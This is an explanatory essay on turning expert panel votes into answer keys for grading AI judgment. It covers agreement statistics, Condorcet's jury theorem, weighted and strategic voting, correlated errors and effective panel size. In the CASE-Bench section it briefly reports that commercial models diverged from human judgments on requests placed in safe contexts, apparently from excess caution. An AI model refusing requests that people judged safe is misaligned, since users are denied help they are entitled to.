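# Expert panel votes as ground truth for grading AI judgment

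## How expert votes become labels for grading AI

Most tests of AI systems are benchmarks, which are lists of questions with an answer key. Researchers count how many answers the system gets right. The key is easy to make for arithmetic or programming, since anyone can redo the sum or run the program. It is much harder to make for questions such as which of two research plans is more promising, or whether a chatbot should explain lock-picking to a stranger. These questions call for value judgments, which are verdicts on what is better, worse, right or important, and nobody can look up the answers.

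When answers are hard to verify, test makers usually ask experts instead. Several experts judge the same item, the test makers combine their verdicts into one answer, called a panel label, and a model earns a point for giving the same answer. The label counts as correct only because a group of experts, or a procedure applied to their ratings, produced it. In *TASTE*, a test of how well models judge AI safety research proposals, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) hold that human judgment has to serve as the answer key when a task is sufficiently hard to verify.

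In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue against replacing expert votes with cheaper ratings from the public or AI models. They write for Forum AI, a company that builds expert-based evaluations, so they have a stake in the answer, but their argument is reasonable. Members of the public cannot reliably say whether medical advice is sound. AI models can rate thousands of answers, but two models may both rate an answer as balanced when a specialist would not. Goldfarb and colleagues also cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that expert intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Some value judgments don't meet these conditions well. For example, a reviewer who rejects a research proposal rarely finds out what it would have achieved.

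### From a list of items to a score

The first step is choosing the items. For a test of how AI systems report the news, Goldfarb and colleagues took prompts from forums and social media, had experts write trickier ones, and filled the gaps with synthetic prompts. They aim to keep 65% of the set fixed from one round to the next so that scores stay comparable, and they keep the prompts secret so that AI companies cannot optimise for them. The choice of items affects how much the experts will agree. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that a hate speech dataset made up of obvious cases can show very high agreement with hardly any instructions.

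To choose its experts, Forum AI gives candidates practice cases, some of them deliberately ambiguous, and judges them more on how carefully they reason than on whether they reach its own answer. It also tries to cover a range of professional and intellectual backgrounds. This range matters because recruitment can remove a disagreement before anyone votes, if the people who would have dissented were never invited. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, count this among the ways AI developers lose minority views without noticing.

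Each expert fills in a ballot with a choice, a score or a ranking. Forum AI's experts do this without seeing one another's answers. The form of the ballot limits what an expert can express. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes a rater who thinks that both "yes" and "no" are reasonable answers but has to tick one box. If the rater ticks "yes", the ballot doesn't show that "no" also seemed reasonable.

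Instructions can change the ballots even more. Röttger and colleagues split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group sort the same 200 Twitter posts into hateful and not hateful. Average agreement was 73.9% in the group that gave its personal feeling and 93.7% in the group with detailed guidelines. It was only 72.5% in a control group with a short definition of hate speech, so the increase came from the detail in the guidelines. The annotators with detailed guidelines agreed more because they were applying one standard that somebody else had written, and that standard may be a poor one. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell a story about researchers at UCLA who wanted high agreement on violence in television shows. They achieved it with a scheme that put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime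 series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

An aggregation rule turns the experts' votes on an item into one label. Majority vote is common, but some test makers average the scores, have the experts discuss the item, or send it to a tie-breaker. Forum AI combines several of these methods. A senior expert settles ordinary disagreements, and a larger group handles cases where reasonable people differ deeply, voting if it cannot agree. The finished answer key doesn't show whether a label came from two experts who agreed at once, one senior expert's ruling, or a narrow majority.

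Some test makers also drop the items on which the experts disagreed most. According to Kraus and Kroll, the reasoning is that disagreement marks an item as too hard. Baig and colleagues also filter for agreement, because they see no clear answer key where researchers differ. The remaining items come from the less contested part of the field, and a good score on them is weak evidence of how well an AI would do on the rest of the field.

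The last step is to run the model on the same items and compare its answers with the labels. The standard score is the agreement rate, the share of items on which the two match. Often the model being tested will itself be used as a grader. Forum AI uses its labels to calibrate an automated judge, which then rates other AI systems' answers with no expert present, so any oddity in the labels can affect many later ratings.

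### A published case: CASE-Bench

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI models judge the safety of a request as people do when given its context. To take an invented example, a question about lock-picking seems safer at a locksmiths' school than in a message from someone outside a neighbour's door. The benchmark pairs each of 450 harmful-looking queries from an older test, SORRY-Bench, with one context meant to make it safe and another meant to make it unsafe, giving 900 items.

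Sun and colleagues had about 21 crowd annotators judge each item. The annotators weren't experts, but the labelling works the same way. Earlier safety tests had mostly relied on a few annotators per item. Sun and colleagues instead calculated beforehand how many they would need to detect a real difference between conditions, and they found that context had a large effect on what people called safe.

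The label is the majority's verdict. With 21 voters, an 11 to 10 split and a unanimous vote produce the same label, and a model loses one point for missing either. The project's code repository, BriansIDP's *CASE-Bench*, includes the individual votes and the percentage who chose "safe", so readers can tell close calls from clear ones. According to the repository, everything in the category of child-related crimes counts as unsafe whatever the context, following SORRY-Bench. This seems sensible, but it means that a small part of the answer key comes from a rule the test's makers adopted rather than from a vote.

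Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page lists how often seven models, all now old, agreed with the human majority. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest agreement rate, at 0.89, and GPT-4o had the lowest, at 0.78. Sun and colleagues noted that commercial models in particular differed from human judgment in the safe contexts. Presumably they were too cautious there.

### Agreement that luck would produce anyway

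Whether an agreement rate of 0.78 is good depends on how lopsided the labels are. If a panel found 80 of 100 chatbot replies acceptable, a model that labeled every reply "acceptable" would have an agreement rate of 0.80.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write pₒ for the observed agreement rate and pₑ for the rate one would expect if the two judges kept their overall habits but matched only by chance. Then

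κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the most that anyone could have achieved beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for what luck would give, and negative for anything worse. Here is a model that does try to read the replies:

| | Panel: acceptable | Panel: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: acceptable | 75 | 15 | 90 |
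| Model: unacceptable | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The panel and the model agree on 75 + 5 = 80 replies, so pₒ is 0.80. By chance they would both say "acceptable" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and both say "unacceptable" with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so pₑ is 0.74. Kappa is 0.06 / 0.26, or about 0.23. The model that never reads has the same agreement rate but a kappa of 0. If the panel and the model had each called half of the replies acceptable, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

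Cohen's kappa is for two judges. Kraus and Kroll recommend Fleiss' kappa for larger groups when everyone rates every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when some raters skip items. Correcting for chance can lower the agreement score sharply. In the hate speech experiment, the annotators who went by personal feeling agreed 73.9% of the time, but their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.20, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement. The group with detailed guidelines had a kappa of 0.78.

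A judge's high kappa against panel labels may partly reflect access to the panel's definitions. Goldfarb and colleagues compared a judge that had the experts' standards built in with two that AI coding agents had designed from a short task description. On spotting bad sources, the expert-guided judge reached a kappa of 0.79, and the others reached 0.30 and 0.03. The researchers conclude that experts hold tacit knowledge that a capable model cannot recover alone. That may be true, but the panel had its own definition of a bad source (commercial, informal, state-controlled, or writing outside its competence). Some of the gap must come from the coding agents not knowing that definition and having to invent their own.

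### What a panel label stands for

There are at least three things that a label might be, and test makers do not always say which one they have in mind.

One interpretation, the truth reading, is that a label made from expert votes estimates a truth that doesn't depend on what the panel thinks. In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) describe a view of voting in which some candidates really are better than others and each vote is a noisy estimate of their quality. Condorcet's jury theorem, the classic argument that majorities tend to be right, also assumes this setting.

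On the preference reading, the experts want different things and voting finds a compromise among them, so there is no underlying correct answer for the votes to estimate. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) describes the same split in political theory, where one camp values elections for finding the right answer and the other holds that an answer is right because a proper procedure produced it.

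On the more modest forecast reading, a label is a prediction of what other qualified experts would say if asked. Baig and colleagues take a similar approach when they measure the quality of their labels by how often other researchers agree.

Suppose a model sees 100 pairs of research proposals and picks the panel's favourite in 80. On the truth reading, the panel can be wrong. If it chose the better proposal in 90 pairs, the model could have done so in as few as 70, if it copied all ten of the panel's mistakes, or as many as 90, if it avoided them all. A flawless model would score 90 on this test, while a model that always matched the panel would score 100. On the preference reading, the panel cannot be mistaken, though it can be badly chosen or its votes badly counted. The score measures only how often the model agreed with this panel. On the forecast reading, 80 is hard to interpret without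 knowing how often a fresh expert would match the same labels. If a fresh expert would match 79, the model does about as well as the expert. If a fresh expert would match 95, the model does much worse.

Goldfarb and colleagues write that expert consensus is not objective truth, and that they do not yet know whether an equally qualified panel would have produced materially different labels. Their labels therefore can't simply be read as truth, and reading them as forecasts of another panel's votes remains untested. The CASE-Bench labels seem most naturally read as preferences. On that reading, GPT-4o's score of 0.78 measures how closely the model matches a group of annotators, so it would be a mistake to call the model 22% unsafe.

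### Noise and bias

Experts' votes can be wrong because of noise or bias. Olivier Sibony, who wrote the book *Noise* with Daniel Kahneman and Cass Sunstein, told McKinsey Quarterly that noise is unwanted variability in professional judgments, as when two doctors give the same patient different diagnoses. In the same interview, Kahneman defined bias as the average error. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* uses a shooting range as an example. A biased team's shots land systematically off target, so one can predict roughly where the next shot will go.

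Rater noise is the part of an expert's judgment that would come out differently on another occasion, because of tiredness or a misread paragraph, for example. Rater bias is a systematic tendency to err in one direction. Suppose a proposal deserves 6 out of 10. Five noisy experts might give it 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, for an average of 6. Five experts who all favor its method might give it 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9, for an average of 8. The second panel agrees more closely, but its average is 2 points too high, so close agreement doesn't prove that a panel is accurate.

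Some disagreement is not error. Guerdan and colleagues separate lapses of attention from real differences in how people understand the task, which would remain if everyone retook the test well rested. Whether a shared leaning counts as a bias also depends on what the label stands for. If it stands for the truth, the leaning is a mistake. If it stands for the panel's preference, the leaning is part of that preference. If it stands for a forecast of the wider profession's view, the leaning does harm only if the profession does not share it.

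Pooling expert votes reduces noise because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the experts share. Adding fifty more experts with the same bias would make the average steadier but leave it just as biased.

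## Condorcet's jury theorem and what it requires of a panel

How much a panel gains from pooling its votes depends on how good its members are. The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published the classic result on this, now called Condorcet's jury theorem, in 1785. The theorem applies to a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same competence p, the probability of picking the correct option, and the votes are independent, so learning that one voter is right gives no hint about the others. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its reliability rises as the group grows, until it is almost certain to be right in a very large group. If p is below one half, a majority is less likely to be right than a single voter, and its reliability falls as the group grows, until it is almost certain to be wrong.

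Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, collect this result and a dozen relatives. For an odd number n of voters, the majority is right whenever at least (n + 1)/2 of them are, so its chance of being right is

Pₙ = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n. If five experts are each right 60% of the time, exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346, exactly four with probability 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259, and all five with probability 0.6⁵ = 0.078. These add up to 0.683, so the majority is right about 68% of the time.

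| Competence of each expert | 1 expert | 3 experts | 5 experts | 9 experts | 21 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% | 17% |
| 0.55 | 55% | 57% | 59% | 62% | 68% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% | over 99% |

The theorem is best known for its result about very large groups, but expert panels are small. If five experts are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is still wrong almost a third of the time, and it would take roughly 65 such experts for the vote to be right 95% of the time. These figures are optimistic because they assume that experts vote independently, and experts who share evidence and training don't.

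Adding experts to a small panel improves its accuracy only a little because the extra votes rarely change the result. Suppose two more experts join the five. They change the result only if the first five split 3 to 2 and both newcomers side with the minority. The first five are wrong by one vote with probability 0.23, and both newcomers are right with probability 0.36, so the newcomers correct a wrong label 8.3% of the time. But the first five are right by one vote with probability 0.35, and both newcomers are wrong with probability 0.16, so they also overturn a correct label 5.5% of the time. The net gain in accuracy from the two extra experts is 2.8 percentage points.

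At p = 0.4 the two percentages swap. Each added pair of experts now overturns correct labels more often than wrong ones, making the panel less accurate. Even a sensible expert can do worse than a coin flip by relying on a misleading cue, such as polished writing in a set of research proposals where the weaker projects have the better writers.

A single competence figure can therefore mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people may be right more often than not over a broad range of questions and still be wrong more often than not on the confusing ones. Suppose a test has 100 items, and each expert has a competence of 0.7 on 75 of them and 0.3 on the other 25. The average is 0.6, as before. As the panel grew, it would get more of the 75 right and more of the 25 wrong, so its score would approach 75. On the 25 misleading items, about 70% of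 a large panel would choose the wrong option.

Similar results exist for other kinds of ballots. With more than two options, the correct one can win without a majority. If experts choose it 40% of the time and each of two wrong options 30% of the time, it will almost certainly come first in a large enough panel. For grades, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem by Michael Morreau about the median, the middle grade when all the grades are in order. The median becomes reliable as the panel grows if each expert has less than a 50% chance of grading too high and less than a 50% chance of grading too low. An expert who is right 30% of the time, too generous 45% and too harsh 25% meets this condition. One who is right 20% of the time, too generous 60% and too harsh 20% does not, and a large panel of such experts would settle on a grade that is too high.

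### Experts of unequal competence

Real panels mix stronger and weaker experts, and the majority of a small panel can be wrong more often than right even when average competence is above one half. Grofman and colleagues give the example of three voters with competences of 1, 0.28 and 0.28. Their average is 0.52, but the majority is right only 48% of the time, because the two weaker voters outvote the one who is always right whenever they are both wrong. In a very large group, an average above one half is enough to make the majority more likely right than wrong.

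Adding weaker experts to a panel can make its majority vote more or less accurate. If three experts are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. Adding two experts who are each right 70% of the time raises this to 90.8%, but adding two who are each right 60% of the time lowers it to 86.9%. In this case, the two new experts must each be right more than two thirds of the time to improve the panel's accuracy.

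An alternative is to keep the weaker experts and give their votes less weight. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) and *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) give the best weights, and the derivation is short. Assume that options A and B are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes, that the votes are independent, and that each expert i's competence pᵢ is the same whichever option is correct.

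If A is correct, the probability of seeing the actual ballots is pᵢ for each expert who chose A, times 1 − pᵢ for each expert who chose B. If B is correct, the pᵢ and 1 − pᵢ trade places. Dividing the first product by the second gives the odds that A is correct:

odds for A = (product of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over A's supporters) / (product of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over B's supporters)

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. A is the better bet exactly when its supporters have the larger total weight, where each expert's weight is

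wᵢ = log( pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) )

These weights are optimal because they always pick the more probable option. An expert who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One who is right less often gets a negative weight, so that expert's vote for A counts in favor of B. With natural logarithms, a competence of 0.6 gives a weight of 0.41, 0.8 gives 1.39, and 0.9 gives 2.20.

Suppose a panel has one expert with accuracy 0.9 and four with accuracy 0.6. Under simple majority, the panel is right if the strong expert and at least two of the others are right (0.9 × 0.821 = 0.739), or if the strong expert is wrong and at least three of the others are right (0.1 × 0.475 = 0.048). The total is about 79%, below the strong expert's 90%. The four weaker experts have a combined weight of 1.62, less than the strong expert's 2.20, so the optimal rule follows the strong expert however the other four vote. It would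 take six experts at 0.6, all voting the other way, to outweigh the one at 0.9.

Sometimes the best rule uses more than one expert's vote. Shapley and Grofman describe a panel with two experts who are each right 90% of the time and three who are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than following either strong expert alone. The optimal rule follows the two strong experts when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't. This rule is right 92.7% of the time.

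The same weights show how reliable a close vote is. If all the experts have a competence of 0.6 and both options started out equally likely, each vote for A cancels one for B, and only the margin matters. A 5 to 0 vote is right 88% of the time, a 4 to 1 vote 77%, and a 3 to 2 vote 60%. An 11 to 10 vote is also right 60% of the time, so the label is no more reliable than one expert's opinion.

In practice, test makers seldom know how competent their experts are. Berend and Sapir, in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, call the assumption of full information about competence very restrictive. Competence can be estimated from the votes themselves, but weighting votes by a bad estimate can make a panel less accurate than a simple majority. If five experts are each right 60% of the time, but a test maker believes a famous one is right 90% of the time, following that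 expert instead of the majority lowers accuracy from 68% to 60%. Grofman and colleagues also report unfinished work suggesting that in large groups the optimal weights do not improve much on simple majority. Without good evidence about who is better, equal votes seem safer.

### Whether a value question has a correct answer

This arithmetic assumes the truth reading of a label, on which one option is correct regardless of what the panel thinks. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call this the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. On the preference reading, no option is correct independently of the panel, so competence is undefined.

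Defenders of the theorem think many questions about values have correct answers. Hawthorne, in *Voting in Search of the Public Good*, argues that voters are at least sometimes trying to identify which policy would best promote the public good, and they can get this wrong. Ethicists who decide which of two acts is worse could likewise be looking for a correct answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a standard that a society constructed for itself is enough, as long as it did so before the vote, so the theorem doesn't require moral facts that exist independently of people. For example, whether a chatbot's reply breaks a medical code of ethics can have a correct answer even though people wrote the code.

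Shapley and Grofman add that many apparent disagreements about ends are disagreements about what an action would lead to. Two reviewers may both want fewer accidents with AI systems and differ only about which project would prevent more of them. That question has a correct answer, even if nobody ever learns it. Much of what reviewers of research proposals argue about is probably of this kind.

The economist Duncan Black, who rediscovered Condorcet's work in the twentieth century, rejected the idea that elections have an independent standard of correctness. If he was right, votes on values have no correct answer to track, as on the preference reading. Suppose one reviewer prizes originality and another prizes reliable results, and they rank two proposals differently. Each may have ranked them perfectly by their own standard, leaving no mistake for pooling to remove. A majority vote would then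 reveal which standard is more common on the panel, and a larger panel would reveal it more precisely. Shapley and Grofman accept this limit on their models, which they do not intend for groups whose preferences differ so much that the members could not agree, even in principle, on the criteria.

Sometimes the only problem is that the question is vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a presidential election, where voters might be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. "Which proposal is better?" is vague in the same way. A test maker can fix this by asking, for example, which proposal is more likely to produce a working method within two years. But that question is narrower, and a model that agreed with the experts would have shown good judgment only on that question.

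Even if moral questions have correct answers, the theorem also needs experts who find those answers more than half the time, and nobody can check this without an independent answer key. The philosopher David Estlund believes that political questions have correct answers, but he rejects the theorem largely because he doubts its assumption about competence. For test makers, competence seems a more serious problem than whether correct answers exist. They could settle for a loose notion of correctness, but if the experts are right only 40% of the time, adding experts makes the labels worse, and test makers couldn't tell from the votes that this was happening.

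#### Redefining the correct answer

For questions with no correct answer, Shapley and Grofman suggest treating as correct whatever a majority of an infinitely large electorate would choose. A voter's competence is then the probability that they agree with that majority. If 60% of a profession prefers proposal A, an expert drawn at random has a competence of 0.6 by definition, and a majority of five such experts will prefer A 68% of the time.

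This makes the theorem a result about opinion polling, which suits the forecast reading of a label. It also rules out competence below one half, since a random member of a profession agrees with its majority at least half the time. But test makers rarely pick experts at random, and a panel that a company recruits through its own contacts could easily favor the minority view. The labels are also least reliable on the questions experts disagree about most. If the profession splits 55 to 45, a random panel of five matches its majority only 59% of the time, and a panel of nine only 62%. The profession's majority may itself be wrong about which proposal would do more good.

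#### Authority without truth

Political philosophers have another answer, which is that a vote can deserve respect even when its result is mistaken.

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund calls his version of this view epistemic proceduralism. He thinks the appeal to Condorcet's theorem faces fatal obstacles, and he proposes a weaker requirement: a law can have authority if it comes from a fair procedure that tends to do better than chance and that people could accept despite their disagreements. The law's authority does not depend on its being correct, so citizens who lost the vote can think it mistaken and still have reason to obey it.

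Critics attack this position from opposite sides. Hawthorne and other defenders of jury theorems think voting can do more to help find the truth than Estlund allows. Fabienne Peter, in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, questions what she calls the standard account of epistemic democracy, on which a correct decision exists independently of how people actually decide. Estlund accuses some theorists who rely on procedure alone of "political nihilism", which Trejo-Mathys defines as the view that no appropriate standards exist for judging political decisions.

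The procedural reply does not help much with answer keys, whoever is right about democracy. A country needs one law on a disputed matter, and its citizens need a reason to live with it. Nobody has to live under a benchmark's answer key, and a model breaks no rule by disagreeing with a fairly produced label. The score is supposed to be evidence about the model's judgment, so it matters whether the labels are right.

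The reply is stronger when a label works as a policy. A company has to decide whether its chatbot will explain lock-picking, even if reasonable people disagree, and a fair vote is a respectable way to decide. But then it is unclear why only experts should vote. Estlund himself opposes rule by the wise, partly because the people left out could reasonably dispute who counts as wise. Users and neighbors affected by the chatbot's behavior could raise the same objection to a panel of experts.

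### Strategic voting

The theorem also assumes that voters report what they believe. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that this assumption can fail even when all voters want the group to be right. In their model, sincere voting by everyone is not a Nash equilibrium, meaning that at least one voter could do better by changing only how they vote.

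An expert's vote changes the panel's decision only when the others are tied, and a tie is itself informative. Suppose five experts look for a serious flaw in a proposal, and half of all proposals have one. An expert notices a real flaw 60% of the time and imagines one in a sound proposal 10% of the time. Seeing a flaw multiplies the odds that the proposal is flawed by 0.6/0.1 = 6, while seeing none multiplies them by 0.4/0.9 = 0.44.

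An expert who saw no flaw in a proposal would sincerely vote "sound". Under majority rule, that vote decides the label only if two colleagues saw a flaw and two did not. With two experts seeing a flaw and three seeing none, the odds of a flaw are 6² × 0.44³, or about 3 to 1. An expert who wants the label to be right should therefore vote "flawed", despite having seen no flaw. If every expert reasoned this way, the votes would no longer show who had seen a flaw.

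A better aggregation rule solves the problem. In this example, two reports of a flaw are enough to make a flaw more likely than not. If the test maker labels a proposal "flawed" whenever at least two experts say so, sincere voting becomes rational again, and the labels are right about 92% of the time, compared with 84% for sincere voting under majority rule. The example also gives a reason to doubt simple majority whenever one kind of verdict is more informative than the other.

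Real voters probably seldom behave like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that people may be unable or unwilling to do the reasoning, that discussion before the vote can make strategic voting less likely, and that many people care about voting honestly. In a large electorate, the wish to vote honestly easily outweighs the strategic motive, because one vote almost never decides the outcome. *Sincere Voting in Large Elections* (Meirowitz and Acharya, 2015) also found that sincere voting can be rational in a large electorate when the model includes some voters with no evidence either way.

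Expert panels are small, so the arguments about large electorates don't apply. On a panel of five experts who are each right 60% of the time, any one expert's vote breaks a tie among the other four 35% of the time. Even so, this kind of strategy seems unlikely among paid raters. They often don't know how the test maker will combine the votes, they have hundreds of items to get through, and most have no particular stake in the final label.

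Pay is a more plausible source of insincere votes. If a company drops raters who often disagree with the majority, a rater does best by guessing what the others will choose. John Maynard Keynes described a similar game in 1936, a beauty contest in which players try to predict whom other people will find beautiful. Raters who vote this way will agree more, but a rater who notices something the others missed has a reason to keep quiet about it. Experts can also have a stake in the result, for example if the winning proposals belong to their own line of research. Test makers can reduce these problems by not tying pay to agreement, and by asking experts to declare their interests and skip the items concerned.

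## Shared errors and the effective size of a panel

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that experts make their mistakes independently, but experts in one field often make the same mistake for the same reason. They have read the same papers and learned the same methods, and some have the same employer. They also judge the same items, so if an impressive pilot study distracts from a fatal flaw in a research proposal, most reviewers are likely to miss the flaw.

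Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, draw such influences as arrows from causes to opinions. Two experts who never speak can still have correlated opinions if one cause affects both. The cause may be evidence, such as fingerprints, or something irrelevant, such as the weather. If sunshine makes jurors more lenient, one juror's vote to acquit is a sign that the day is sunny, and therefore that the next juror will acquit too.

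Experts can also influence one another directly. If most of a panel blindly follows one opinion leader, the majority is no more accurate than the leader. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* describes a model of how much of this a panel can tolerate. Suppose experts are right 70% of the time when they think for themselves, but each has a 20% chance of copying the leader instead. When the leader is wrong, each expert is still right 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the time, so a large panel outvotes the leader. If the chance of copying is 40%, this falls to 42%, and a large panel repeats the leader's mistakes. The tipping point is a copying chance of 1 − 1/(2p), where p is an expert's chance of being right when thinking independently, which gives about 29% in this example.

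### Counting effective votes

The effective panel size is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the correlated votes actually cast. To derive it, give each vote a score of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose these scores all have the same variance, σ². The average of m independent scores has variance σ²/m, so it becomes steadier as m grows. If n scores have an average correlation of r between pairs, their average has variance

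σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Setting this equal to σ²/m and solving for m gives the effective panel size:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With nine votes and r = 0.4, the effective panel size is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.4) = 9/4.2, or about 2.1, so the nine experts' votes provide about as much information as two independent votes.

If two experts are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 58% of the time, compared with 30% if their errors were independent.

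| Average correlation | 3 experts | 5 experts | 9 experts | 21 experts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 21 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

If r stays constant as the panel grows, the effective size cannot exceed 1/r. At r = 0.4, going from 5 experts to 21 increases the effective size by less than half a vote. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found similar limits for experts who give numerical estimates.

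The formula exactly matches the variance of the share of correct votes, but it only approximates how often the majority is right. Two panels with the same r can differ in accuracy, because the same r can come from a few items that nearly everyone gets wrong or from many items that small groups get wrong. A high agreement rate doesn't prove that r is high, since r measures correlation between errors and good experts often vote alike because they are right.

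### When everyone has the same evidence

Suppose the wind blows an innocent person's hair onto a crime scene. The jurors all find the hair incriminating, and adding more jurors wouldn't help, because they would be looking at the same hair. Dietrich and List (2002) use this example in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* to introduce a version of the jury theorem in which the truth affects the votes only through evidence the jurors share.

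The model includes an imaginary ideal observer, who interprets the evidence as well as anyone could. Each juror has a better than even chance of voting as the ideal observer would, and the jurors misread the evidence independently. As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal observer's verdict, so the chance that the majority is right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Jurors can notice different details, as long as none has information beyond the shared evidence.

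In the version published in 2004, Dietrich and List add that many expert panels are arguably in this position. Reviewers who score research proposals from the same few pages seem to be an example.

Suppose the evidence points to the better proposal on 80% of items and to the worse one on the other 20%, and each expert has a 70% chance of interpreting it as the ideal observer would. An expert is then right 70% of the time on the ordinary items and 30% of the time on the misleading ones, or 62% overall. The table compares a panel of these experts with a panel whose members err independently and are right 62% of the time on every item.

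| Panel size | Independent errors | One-fifth of items misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 5 | 72% | 70% |
| 9 | 77% | 74% |
| 21 | 87% | 78% |
| Very large | approaches 100% | approaches 80% |

The difference is small for small panels, grows with panel size, and is larger for unanimous votes. A 9 to 0 vote is right almost 99% of the time if the experts err independently, but only 80% of the time with the misleading items, because experts are about as likely to be unanimous on a misleading item as on an ordinary one.

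The average correlation here is only about 0.11, which limits the effective panel size to about nine. A majority vote of nine independent experts, each right 62% of the time, would be right 77% of the time, so the formula's estimate is close to the true limit of 80%.

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the two assumptions of a jury theorem, that voters are competent and that their votes are independent, are hard to defend together. Averaged over all items, experts may well be right more often than not, but their errors are correlated. On a single item, with its evidence held fixed, their votes may well be independent, but they are usually wrong if the item is misleading. *Jury Theorems* replaces the competence assumption with a weaker one: items on which experts are right 70% of the time must be at least as common as items on which they are right 30% of the time, and likewise for 60% and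 40%, and so on. Larger panels are then more accurate, although their accuracy usually levels off below 100%.

A larger panel can be less accurate than a smaller one if experts are wrong more often than right on some items. Suppose experts are right 90% of the time on 60% of the items and 45% of the time on the other 40%. One expert is right 72% of the time and a panel of five about 76%, but as the panel grows very large, its accuracy falls toward 60% because it gets nearly all of the second group wrong.

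#### Correlation that fades as the panel grows

In 1992 Krishna Ladha reached the more optimistic result that the jury theorem's conclusion still holds when votes are correlated, if their average correlation is low enough. Dietrich and List note that in earlier models of this kind, correlation usually makes the majority's accuracy rise more slowly without changing the limit it approaches.

Both results can be right, because they describe different patterns of correlation. Suppose reviewers come from labs of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between labmates and none between labs. A hundred reviewers from 20 labs then have an effective size of 33, and a thousand from 200 labs have one of 333. The effective size is only a third of the number of reviewers, but it has no upper limit, because the average correlation over all pairs keeps falling as more labs join. A misleading proposal does impose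 a limit, because it affects every pair of reviewers, including those from unconnected labs.

### Nine AI judges worth about two votes

Test makers often use several AI models as a panel of judges, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much the judges' mistakes differ. The nine judges came from seven model families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Stronger models have since replaced most of these.

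In the main task, MNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Kohli took 1,000 items from ChaosNLI, where 100 people answered every item, and chose equal numbers with low, medium and high human disagreement. The majority answer counted as correct. Kohli repeated the test on SNLI, AlphaNLI and RewardBench. SNLI has the same task with different sentences. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. In RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two AI answers, and the answer key doesn't come from the 100 people.

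Kohli calculated the correlation between the errors of each of the 36 pairs of judges and put the average into the formula above. Kohli also simulated how accurate the majority would have been if the judges had erred independently, with each judge keeping its own pattern of errors, including its weakness on harder items.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
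| Effective panel size | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Majority of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
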